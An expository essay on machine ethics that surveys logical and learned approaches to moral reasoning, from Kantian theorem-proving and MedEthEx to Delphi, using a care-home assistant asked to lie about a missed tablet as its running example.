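The philosopher John Searle gave rules of redescription a standard form, "X counts as Y in context C". In a football match, putting the ball between the posts counts as scoring a goal, but it doesn't when the players are warming up. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, treat such statements as forms of classification and use modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to separate three readings of them. The weakest reading is contextual classification, which a logician could write as

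□_C (X → Y)

meaning that in every situation belonging to context C, whatever is X is also Y. The strongest reading is a constitutive rule, which helps to make the context what it is.

The care home has examples of both. If every resident on the second floor has epilepsy, living there is a reliable sign of the condition. When someone without epilepsy moves in, the generalisation becomes false, but the move doesn't give her epilepsy. If the home has a rule that a dose not taken by nine o'clock counts as missed, however, a resident who takes her tablet at five past nine has missed her dose, because the rule makes it a missed dose.

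The assistant can use counts-as rules to derive a verdict line by line. To keep the derivation short, it leaves out the duty to protect people from serious harm, which also counts against answering yes.

| Line | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daughter asks whether her mother took the tablet. | Fact, from the call |
| 2 | In an ordinary conversation, answering yes when someone asks whether a thing happened counts as stating that it happened. | Counts-as rule |
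| 3 | Answering yes would be stating that the mother took the tablet. | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The log has an entry that she did not take it. | Fact, from the log |
| 5 | In this program, whatever is in the log counts as what the assistant believes. | Counts-as rule |
| 6 | The assistant believes the statement in line 3 to be false. | Lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | The assistant would answer yes in order to make the daughter believe it. | Fact, from the mother's request |
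| 8 | A lie is a statement the speaker believes false, made in order to be believed. | Analytic rule |
| 9 | Answering yes would be a lie. | Lines 3, 6, 7 and 8 |
| 10 | There is a duty not to lie. | Substantive moral principle |
| 11 | A duty counts against answering yes. | Lines 9 and 10 |
| 12 | There is a duty to respect a competent adult's wishes about who hears of her treatment, and the mother wants to keep the missed dose from her daughter. | Substantive moral principle and fact |
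| 13 | A duty counts in favour of answering yes. | Line 12 |
| 14 | In a case like this the duty not to lie outweighs the duty in line 12, and an act is wrong if the weightier duty counts against it. | Substantive moral principle |
| 15 | Answering yes is wrong. | Lines 11, 13 and 14 |

A computer can easily check the lines that follow from earlier ones, but the others are less secure. Line 2 would not apply if the daughter had said "answer yes if you can hear me". Line 5 reflects the builders' decision to credit the assistant with beliefs. If they are wrong, answering yes isn't a lie under this definition, although it would deceive the daughter just as much. Line 7 has the same weakness because it credits the assistant with a purpose. Someone who would permit the lie can accept every line up to 13 and reject line 14.

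### Test propositions

Kim and colleagues propose a different way to combine principles with facts. They take the principles from ethical theory rather than having the machine learn them from data. For any plan of action, a principle implies a "test proposition", and the plan is ethical only if that proposition is true. Machine learning helps determine whether it is true.

Their example is a man who steals a watch from an open display in a shop. The first step is to write down his reasons along with his act:

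- C₁(a): agent a would like to possess an item on display in a shop.
- C₂(a): agent a can get away with stealing it.
- A₁(a): agent a will steal it.

His action plan is

(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

where the arrow means that he regards the two reasons as justifying the theft. The plan mentions an item rather than a watch, because Kim and colleagues want it to contain the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, and it makes no difference to this thief that the item is a watch.

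The second step applies the generalisation principle, which states formally the idea behind Hooker and Kim's argument against convenient lies. For a plan with reasons C and act A, it requires

◇ₐP( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe it. Putting in the thief's reasons and act gives the test proposition:

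◇ₐP( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

The thief can rationally believe that a world is possible where everyone steals whenever they want an item and can get away with it, and where he still wants the item, can still get away with taking it, and takes it.

The third step is to compare this with the facts. If everyone stole in these circumstances, shops would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it. C₂(a) would be false, so the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical. Kim and colleagues suggest that a machine could get evidence for this from shop owners' answers about how they would react to widespread theft.

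The generalisation principle is one of three, and the others concern utility and autonomy. Popular opinion can affect the utility test without deciding it. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap, and they make allowances for it. Elsewhere, the same manoeuvre would surprise people and cause accidents. A machine that surveys drivers' attitudes would reach different verdicts in the two places because the attitudes change the consequences. Kim and colleagues do not claim their three principles are exhaustive, so a plan that passes every test might still be wrong.

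They did not build such a system, and the empirical part looks harder than their examples suggest. One test proposition concerns an ambulance whose controller uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, even when there is no emergency. The machine has to predict whether drivers would still give way if all ambulances did this. Traffic data can't be used to predict this directly, because ambulances didn't behave that way when the data was collected. The machine has to extrapolate or rely on people's predictions about themselves.

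The operator ◇ₐ is harder to apply, because data alone can't determine what it is rational to believe. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but has another car close behind. They hold that braking passes the autonomy test because the driver can rationally believe that it might not injure the person behind, even if that is improbable. Not braking fails the test, because the driver can't rationally believe that the pedestrian would escape. Braking is very likely the right answer, but pedestrians do sometimes jump clear, so the principle needs a reason why an improbable escape is enough in one case and not in the other.

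In the care home, the assistant's action plan might be to tell a relative that a resident took her tablet whenever the resident asks it to and the relative will believe it. If every assistant followed this plan, relatives would presumably stop believing assistants, so the plan fails. A much narrower plan might pass. If its reasons include the details of this mother's relationship with this daughter, so few assistants would ever act on them that relatives would go on trusting assistants. The verdict therefore depends on which reasons belong in the plan. Kim and colleagues treat the designer of a self-driving car's software as the agent, and by the same logic the assistant's builders would have to state their reasons.

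### Proofs about maxims

In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) turned a version of the same Kantian test into a working program. The program uses a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. Singh added Kant's principle to this logic as an axiom, using Isabelle, a program that helps users find and check proofs. The addition takes about 100 lines of code.

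The program evaluates maxims, the principles on which people act. A maxim is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money". A person wills the maxim if they do A whenever C holds. The maxim is effective if they achieve G when, and only when, they will it. If the maxim stops being effective when everyone wills it, the axiom prohibits it.

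Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in asking whether an act would still achieve its goal if everyone did it. A test that only asked whether everyone could do the act would not rule out a mother killing her crying children in order to sleep, since all mothers could do this. Korsgaard's test rules it out because, if all mothers did this, she might have died in infancy and so could not count on being alive to sleep.

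The program's treatment of lies and jokes shows how facts enter a proof. In the program, Singh defines a lie as a knowing falsehood told for a goal that requires someone to believe it. Singh adds the factual assumption that if everyone told a certain falsehood, nobody would believe it. The liar's goal would then fail if everyone lied, so the program proves that the lie is prohibited. A joke is also a knowing falsehood, but its goal doesn't require belief, so the program proves that it is permissible.

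Another proof concerns Kant's case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that one may lie to him because he is hiding his own intentions. Singh reports that the program proves the lie permissible. But the comments in the code show that the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions about belief, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. So the program seems to permit the lie because it has no grounds for forbidding it, which is a different reason from Korsgaard's.

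Singh also wrote eight tests, which check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit acts like the mother's. The program passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the logic without Kant's principle passes none. These tests measure faithfulness to Kantian ethics, not whether the verdicts are right. Singh used them while developing the program, so a perfect score is less impressive than it would be on someone else's tests.

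A person still has to turn the situation into a maxim, and Singh calls automating this an open problem. The maxim of lying for easy money if one is named John Doe passes Kant's test, because few people have that name. To exclude the name as morally irrelevant, the program needs an account of relevance. Some critics object that Kant's test forbids a man to marry a man, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians answer that the circumstance in the maxim should be loving a man, not being a man. Singh points out that choosing this wording requires social knowledge, namely that people generally marry for love.

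The assistant's case has the same problem. If the builders write the goal of answering yes as "so that the daughter believes it", the program can prove the answer prohibited. If they write it as "so that the mother keeps her privacy", the goal doesn't include belief, and the program has no more basis for prohibiting the answer than for prohibiting a joke. Before the program can prove the answer prohibited, someone has to add that the mother keeps her privacy only if the daughter believes the answer.

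### Acts, aims and effects

People usually supply this sort of detail without noticing. The legal scholar Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgement as computational, unconscious and innate, and models it on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. A speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. In Mikhail's model, people likewise have a "moral grammar" that takes a scene as input and labels it, for example as "permissible" or "impermissible".

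The standard examples involve runaway trains. In one, a train will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, the only way to save the five is to throw a man in front of the train. Most people think the bystander may divert the train but may not throw the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. A rule based only on the number of deaths can't explain the difference.

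The model explains it by converting each story into a structure before any moral rule applies:

1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Connect them as causes and effects.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad, for instance a person's death as bad.
4. Sort the effects into what the agent was aiming at, the means to it, and side effects.
5. Apply legal categories such as battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent.

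The rules resemble those of criminal law. One forbids intentional killing and battery. Another, the principle of double effect, permits a harmful act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and no less harmful act would achieve the same good. Throwing the man is impermissible because it is battery used as a means of stopping the train. Diverting the train is permissible because the death on the side track is a side effect. Listeners infer that an act is battery or a means from a few sentences about what happens, even if the story uses neither word.

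In the missed-tablet case, this structure distinguishes two responses that a list of consequences might not. If the assistant answers yes, the daughter's false belief is the means of protecting the mother's privacy, and the greater risk of a seizure is a side effect. If the assistant declines to answer and the daughter concludes that all is well, she may hold the same false belief, but it is a side effect too. Someone who expects the two responses to be equally dangerous could therefore still judge them differently.

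A mistake at the fourth stage can reverse a verdict. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) derive verdicts on a train case from four ethical theories. In their Kantian argument for keeping the train on course, one premise is that diverting it treats the worker on the side track as a means of saving the other five. But diverting the train would save the five even if the side track were empty, so it is more natural to call the worker's death a side effect. With that correction, the rule against using people merely as means no longer forbids diverting the train.

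Mikhail's model is most persuasive for killing and injury, the subject of most of its examples. Intention seems to matter less in other areas. The psychologists Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found in 2011 that people tend to condemn incest even when it is accidental, but are much more forgiving of accidental harm. A machine with one conversion procedure for all moral questions might therefore fail to match human judgements outside the area its designers built it for.

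The model describes how people judge, so the principle of double effect still needs a defence even if everyone unconsciously follows it. This section doesn't depend on that defence, because it uses the model only to explain what a description must contain before a principle can apply to it.

### Vehicles in the park

Even a complete description of a situation may leave it unclear whether a rule applies, because the rule's words are vague. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture".

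Teaching by example doesn't avoid the problem. Lanzarone and Gobbo retell Hart's story of two fathers. One tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats before entering a church. The other takes off his own hat and says that this is how to behave. The second boy has to work out which parts of what his father did matter, such as which hand he used.

A fire engine raises a different problem because it is clearly a vehicle, but nobody wants to keep it out of a burning park. Lanzarone and Gobbo handle such cases as they handled lying, with a rule that applies unless the program can prove an exception. Once the program has the information that a vehicle is a fire engine, it no longer concludes that the vehicle is banned.

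Exceptions are easy to get wrong, and Lanzarone and Gobbo's own illustration contains a small mistake. In the code as printed, the conditions for an exception include what the agent was reacting to but not what the agent then did, so someone who has suffered a physical attack has an excuse for any harmful act, including lying. The programmer could fix this in a line or two, but the program would run without reporting an error even if the mistake were left in.

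Lanzarone and Gobbo propose handling vague words by learning from precedent. The program starts with a case to which the vague word applies, some background rules, and a list of plainer words whose application is easy to check. It uses the background rules to prove that the vague word fits the case. It then keeps the conditions used in the proof, stated in the plainer words, and replaces the names with variables so that the resulting rule covers new cases.

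A hierarchy of categories lets the program generalise further. In the paper's example, the program learns a rule about weapons from a case involving a gun. The hierarchy groups weapons and toxic substances under "dangerous objects", so the program can extend the rule to all dangerous objects, but only if someone has stated that the wider category is compatible with the rule. The paper also describes learning by analogy, in which the program transfers a conclusion from one situation to a similar one. When the two situations involve different relations, the programmer has to state which relation corresponds to which.

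The assistant could use this method for the phrase "serious harm". Suppose a resident had a seizure after missing an anti-seizure tablet, and the staff classed this as serious harm. The program might extend the precedent to every drug that prevents seizures, to every prescribed medicine, or to vitamins as well. If it extends the precedent too little, the assistant may ignore a missed heart tablet, and if it extends it too far, the assistant will call a nurse when a resident misses a vitamin C tablet. Whoever decides which categories are compatible therefore makes part of the moral judgement for the machine.

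The method also inherits any faults in the background rules. Under one background rule in Lanzarone and Gobbo's example, A kills B if A hates B and possesses a weapon. An armed man who hates his neighbour would therefore count as having killed him, even if he never used the weapon. The example is only meant to illustrate the technique, but it shows that a learned definition can be absurd even when it follows from its premises.

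People's moral views also influence what they think a rule covers. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues report six studies, with 2,541 participants in total, on cases where a rule's literal meaning conflicts with deeper values. Participants' opinions of the rule's value and of the agent's character affected how they applied the rule, and could lead them to depart from its literal meaning.

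Some of this is good judgement. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, asked whether the ban on vehicles would apply to a working military truck that local people wanted to mount in the park as a war memorial. A sensible answer depends on what the ban is for. The effect of the agent's character is harder to defend, since whether a cyclist is a bad person has no bearing on whether his bicycle is a vehicle. A machine that learnt the word from people's decisions could pick up both influences, and it would need another way to tell the good one from the bad. Adding rules about what counts as a vehicle won't remove the need for judgement altogether because, as Kant saw, someone has to apply those rules too.

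### Who supplies the description

In most of the systems built so far, a person describes the facts for the program. Rautenbach and Keet discuss a framework by Christoph Benzmüller and his colleagues that reasons about European data-protection law. It receives a list of claims marked true or false, for instance that a person is a European citizen and that someone processed her data unlawfully, and it concludes that there was a wrong and that the data ought to be erased. Whether the processing was unlawful may be the hardest question in the case, but the program receives the answer as an input. Rautenbach and Keet conclude that such frameworks work only where someone has laid out easily evaluated rules in advance, and that the frameworks can't determine whether a harm outweighs a benefit.

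Jeremy, a utilitarian program by Anderson and Anderson's group, can compare harms and benefits only because its user supplies the numbers. The user enters the available actions, roughly how much pleasure each would give each person, and how likely that is. Jeremy then recommends the action with the greatest net pleasure. For the missed tablet, the user would have to estimate how bad a seizure would be for the mother, how likely it is, and how much she values her privacy, which is most of the work of comparing the harms and benefits.

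In *A proposal for ethically traceable artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2017) suggested tagging the paths through a program's code with Kant's forms of judgement, such as universal, negative and hypothetical, so that another process could monitor them. Tucker did not implement or test the idea.

Language models are the obvious candidates for turning ordinary descriptions into formulas, since they can read a care worker's note and write logical notation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) combines language models with formal logic and lets users vary the logic. It draws on deontic logics like those Singh used. In such a combination, the language model can supply the description that Singh's program lacks, and the formal part can check each step from that description to the verdict.

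But the formal part can't check whether the description is accurate. Suppose the mother drops her tablet in the bin and tells the assistant "I've dealt with my tablet", and there is no sensor in the cup. A language model might translate this as *took(mother, tablet)*. The assistant could then prove that answering yes to the daughter is not a lie. The proof would be correct by the assistant's own definition, since it would believe its answer, but the mother would still not have taken her medicine. To prevent this, the assistant would have to notice that "dealt with" is an odd way to describe swallowing a tablet, and ask the mother what she meant.

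## How rules are learned from judged cases

The assistant's derivation needed a premise that the duty not to lie outweighs the duty to respect the mother's wishes. Ross had no formula for such conflicts and left them to intuition. The builders could write the premise themselves, or they could have a program learn it from judged cases, which are descriptions of situations paired with people's verdicts. Researchers have tried learning from such cases with logic programs, a small neural network and language models.

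### A rule about refused treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a healthcare worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three prima facie duties are relevant to the choice: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy.

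A person describes each case by scoring both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not. A fully autonomous decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

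The program learnt from four cases:

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die of his infection. The worker should accept this.
2. A patient refuses a medicine that would only relieve some symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this too.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The worker should try again.
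4. A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and his doctor thinks he is refusing because he is depressed. The doctor should try again.

The verdicts came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

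| Case | Trying again | Accepting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | (−4, −4, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −2, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (2, 2, −2) |
| 4 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) |

These four differences are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses the signs and gives four negative examples, in which the first action is worse.

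MedEthEx learns from the examples by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. It starts with the most general rule possible, on which any action is preferable to any other. This covers the negative examples as well, so the program raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty until they drop out. If a positive example drops out with them, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. The result is that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true, where Δ stands for the first action's score minus the second's:

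- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

Under the learned rule, a worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

This dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because the harm has three levels, the benefit has three, and the decision either is or isn't fully autonomous. If the decision is fully autonomous, the rule always favours accepting it. If it isn't, the verdicts are as follows.

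| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues report that the rule covers both the four cases the program had seen and the 14 it had not. Eight of those 14 fall under the first clause, one under the second and five under the third.

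### Why weights are not enough

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and choose the action with the higher total. Anderson and colleagues rejected this as not expressive enough, and no set of positive weights fits both Case 1 and Case 3 of their own examples. Let x, y and z be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3z > 4x + 4y. Case 3 requires 2x + 2y > 2z, and doubling both sides gives 4x + 4y > 4z. Together these imply that 3z > 4z, which is impossible because z is positive.

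According to the ethicists' verdicts, no amount of harm to the patient justifies another attempt at persuasion if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, but a small amount is enough if it isn't. The verdicts therefore don't fit a model in which duties are weighed against each other. The principle behind them is a substantive moral one that can be stated in a single sentence, and a paternalist doctor could reject it.

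The switch also makes the result depend heavily on the autonomy score, which a person supplies. The patient in case 1 has a religious belief that will probably kill him, and the scorer counts his decision as fully autonomous. The patient in case 3 has a false belief about his own body, and the scorer doesn't count his decision as fully autonomous. Many people would agree with both scores, but an atheist might ask what distinguishes the two beliefs. "Irrational fear" is a thick term in the sense used earlier, since calling a fear irrational criticises it. The program learns how to rank the duties only after a person has judged how far each action satisfies them.

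The rule treats harming someone as worse than failing to help. Anderson and colleagues say this supports Ross, who held the same view, but the ranking comes from the ethicists. They gave different verdicts on cases 2 and 3, which have the same scores for beneficence and autonomy and differ only in whether harm is at stake. The program usefully makes their opinion explicit, but it doesn't add evidence that the opinion is right.

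The rule is less reliable outside the 18 cases. For example, an action that does worse than its alternative on every duty, by 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy, still satisfies the second clause, so the rule ranks it as preferable. The better action also satisfies the clause, so the rule ranks each action above the other. This kind of error cannot occur in the dilemma the program was built for, and another judged case would correct it. Anderson and colleagues expected such corrections and compared the process to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to fit each other.

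### The rule in the care home

EthEl, the eldercare system mentioned earlier, reuses this rule, with notifying a supervisor in place of trying again to persuade the patient. A doctor enters the greatest harm that could result from missing a medicine and the number of hours before it would occur, along with the same two figures for lost benefit. The scores for harm and lost benefit rise as the hours pass, and EthEl notifies the supervisor once the rule makes notifying preferable to staying silent.

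When the rule is applied directly to the missed tablet, its answer depends on whether the mother's refusal is fully autonomous, which the assistant doesn't know. She understands what the tablet is for, but that is only one of the conditions for full autonomy. If her refusal is fully autonomous, the assistant should accept it, even though a seizure could be severe. If she skipped the tablet because the last one left her confused, or because she is afraid of it for no good reason, the assistant should alert someone.

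To cover the daughter's question as well, the builders would have to add a duty of truthfulness and collect new verdicts on cases where it conflicts with the other duties. Scores from −2 to +2 allow nine differences per duty, so three duties give 729 combinations and four give 6,561. Most would never occur in a care home, but the ethicists would still need to agree on verdicts for enough of those that do.

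### GenEth and the five ethicists

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that builds its list in conversation with an ethicist. If the ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. Unless one of the verdicts was a mistake, the cases must differ in some morally relevant way that the scores don't capture, so the ethicist has to name a new feature or use a finer scale for an old one.

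One of its domains is whether an automated car should take control from its driver. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver alone. From this the program learns only that an action is preferable if it doesn't do much worse at respecting the driver's autonomy (Δautonomy ≥ −1). In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The first rule gets this wrong, so the program replaces it with a longer one:

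(Δstaying in lane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δstaying in lane ≥ 1

After six cases, the principle has five clauses. One still makes an action preferable merely for being better at staying in the lane, and another does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. If a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving out of its lane, staying satisfies the first of these clauses and swerving satisfies the second. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) specifies that in such a system neither action is then strictly preferable, and the principle gives no ethical reason to choose between them. Few people would accept that conclusion in the pedestrian case. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover every situation a car might face, and the error is easy to find because the principle is short enough to read.

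To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 out of 140 times (88%), and a majority of them matched it on every question. Their answers differed from the system's most often on refused treatment.

The 88% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 60% of the questions were cases from which the system had learnt its principles, so its answers to them were almost certain to match the judgements it had learnt from. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed with the system in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. This is still well above chance, and it is evidence that the project's ethicist holds fairly ordinary views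 for the profession. But the test can't show much about how the principles extend to unfamiliar cases, because only about 11 of the questions were new. Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would increase agreement. It probably would, but it would also point out some of what matters in each case, which the ethicists would otherwise have to notice themselves.

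The method can work without expert agreement. Awad and colleagues apply inductive logic programming to public opinion, including answers from the Moral Machine website, and turn the result into both a rule for a machine and a policy people can read. They admit that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority. Because the policy is readable, the minority can see exactly what it objects to.

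### A network for killing and letting die

All these programs learn a rule that someone can write down. Jonathan Dancy, a defender of moral particularism, denies that people need principles to tell right from wrong, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people learn to do this without principles. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, each of which passes on a number that depends on the numbers it receives. Training follows rules, though not moral ones, for changing the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

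The philosopher Marcello Guarini built such a network, the Moral Case Classifier, and analysed a version of it in 2013. Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or lets the other die. There are six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill" and then "kills". It has 24 hidden units between its input and its output. After each phrase, it copies their values to 24 further units, which act as short-term memory for interpreting the next phrase. Training pushes the single output unit towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

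At first Guarini gave the network a verdict only at the end of each case. Training went much better when the network also had to classify the parts of a case as they arrived, and some networks that learnt nothing useful by the first method succeeded by the second. With the second method, "Jill kills Jack" gets its own verdict, which a motive such as self-defence may then change. This resembles the default rules with exceptions that Lanzarone and Gobbo wrote by hand, except that nobody gives the network the rule.

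Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. To see what it had learnt, he treated the values of its 24 hidden units as coordinates, making each case a point in 24-dimensional space, and found the directions in which the points varied most. Permissible and impermissible cases separate neatly along the first of these directions. The plot is good evidence that the network generalised beyond its training cases, but it does not show how many cases the network judged correctly. Accuracy would only measure agreement with verdicts that Guarini chose, in a world with two people and two kinds of act.

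Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a sick violinist, who will die without nine months' use of the reader's kidneys. She thought it permissible to disconnect him, and argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, and it classified killing someone for the same reason as impermissible. But by one measure of distance, which allows for how widely each group of cases is spread, the killing case can count as closer to the permissible group than to the impermissible one. The network learnt a kind of similarity while learning to classify, without being given information about which cases are alike, and that similarity can conflict with its classification of a case.

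A person who noticed this might reconsider the verdict, as some of Thomson's readers did, but the network can't. Guarini has argued elsewhere that reclassifying cases requires principles. He also doubts that the network vindicates Dancy. He interprets its behaviour using contributory standards, which are rules that give the direction in which a feature counts without making it always decide the matter. Killing counts towards impermissibility and self-defence towards permissibility, but how much each counts can vary from case to case. These standards are close to Ross's prima facie duties. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also by Guarini, adds the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity, and suggests that such standards are attempts to put into words the dimensions along which cases resemble each other.

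A person can describe the network with moral rules, but the network doesn't contain those rules the way MedEthEx contains its four clauses. Guarini and another philosopher could examine the same 326 cases and interpret them differently, and the network's outputs would stay the same whoever was right.

### Delphi

Neither of these approaches can handle a case that someone describes in their own words. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi to do this. They began with a language model, a large neural network that had learnt from text to predict more text, and that already had further training in answering common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers about everyday situations. Delphi takes a short description and produces a short verdict. Its answers can be surprisingly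 sensitive to small changes:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
| Throwing a meatball | It's rude |

Delphi responds differently to saving a child and pleasing one based on the words alone, without anyone first scoring these situations on a list of duties. It therefore does much of the redescribing that the programs discussed earlier leave to their users.

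Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the crowd's. The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the score measures how well Delphi predicts the people it learnt from, on the sort of situation they were asked about. Jiang and colleagues concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching, but GPT-3 was a weak comparison for that purpose because it had learnt to continue web text and had no training in this crowd's opinions or style of answer.

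The public sent more than four million queries to an online version of Delphi and soon found its limits. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* reports that Delphi judged not celebrating Christmas to be wrong and gave traditional Biblical answers to many questions, including whether to wear mixed fabrics. It also describes the system as very easy to break, especially with questions about groups that people on the internet tend to treat badly. Jiang and colleagues themselves report pervasive social biases and inconsistent answers.

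A system can score above 90% and still fail in this way, because a test drawn from a crowd's everyday situations contains few strange cases, while users who want to break the system look for them. The Christmas verdict could also be an accurate summary of associations in the data rather than a failure to learn, in which case a more accurate Delphi would give the same answer.

### The dispute over what Delphi does

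Critics in computational linguistics argued in 2022 that a method that learns to reproduce labels is a poor fit for ethics, because people work out ethical questions together, by arguing within particular societies, rather than by meeting a fixed standard. The critics also objected that the Norm Bank treats brief judgements by crowd workers as the answers a moral machine should give. The game designer Mike Cook, quoted by AI Weirdness, wrote more bluntly that there could be no "working" version of such a system.

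Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, in that it predicts people's moral judgements and doesn't establish what is right. They also appeal to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for ethics that begins with the considered judgements of many people. He later added constraints from a theory of justice, which can overrule popular beliefs. Delphi supplies only the judgements, and Jiang and colleagues present it as a step towards a system that also includes the constraints. They add that powerful AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so leaving human norms out of them isn't a neutral choice.

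The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, makes more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and lists limited awareness of other cultures among Delphi's failures. It also demonstrates a hybrid system that combines learnt judgements with explicit constraints, as Rawls's later work would suggest.

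On the descriptive reading, Delphi can't be charged with deriving an "ought" from an "is". "Most American crowd workers would call this wrong" is an empirical generalisation, and 92.8% is a sensible measure of how well Delphi predicts such facts. But Delphi's output is "It's wrong", so a user who asks whether to tell a relative the truth receives what looks like moral advice, with no mention of crowd workers. Changing the output to "about 80% of people like our participants would disapprove" would fit the descriptive reading. Delphi would then plainly be reporting a survey, and it would make no moral judgements in the sense at issue here, since a claim that people think something is wrong isn't a claim that it is wrong.

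The objection about crowd workers is weaker against learning from cases in general. MedEthEx learns from professional ethicists and Guarini's network from a philosopher, though both could have learnt from crowds. Like Delphi, both systems treat the verdicts they receive as correct. Rawls inspired both MedEthEx and Delphi, but MedEthEx at least produces a principle that the ethicists can read and reject, which is the second half of his method.

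### Current models

Delphi is now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose language models answer moral questions without a separate system. Their developers train them on text and on people's ratings of their answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5, the two train cases described earlier. Seven answered that they would divert the train, and one declined to choose. Six refused to push a person in front of it, one declined to choose, and only Google's Gemini would push. GPT-5 justified diverting the train as minimising total harm and rejected pushing as direct, intentional killing.

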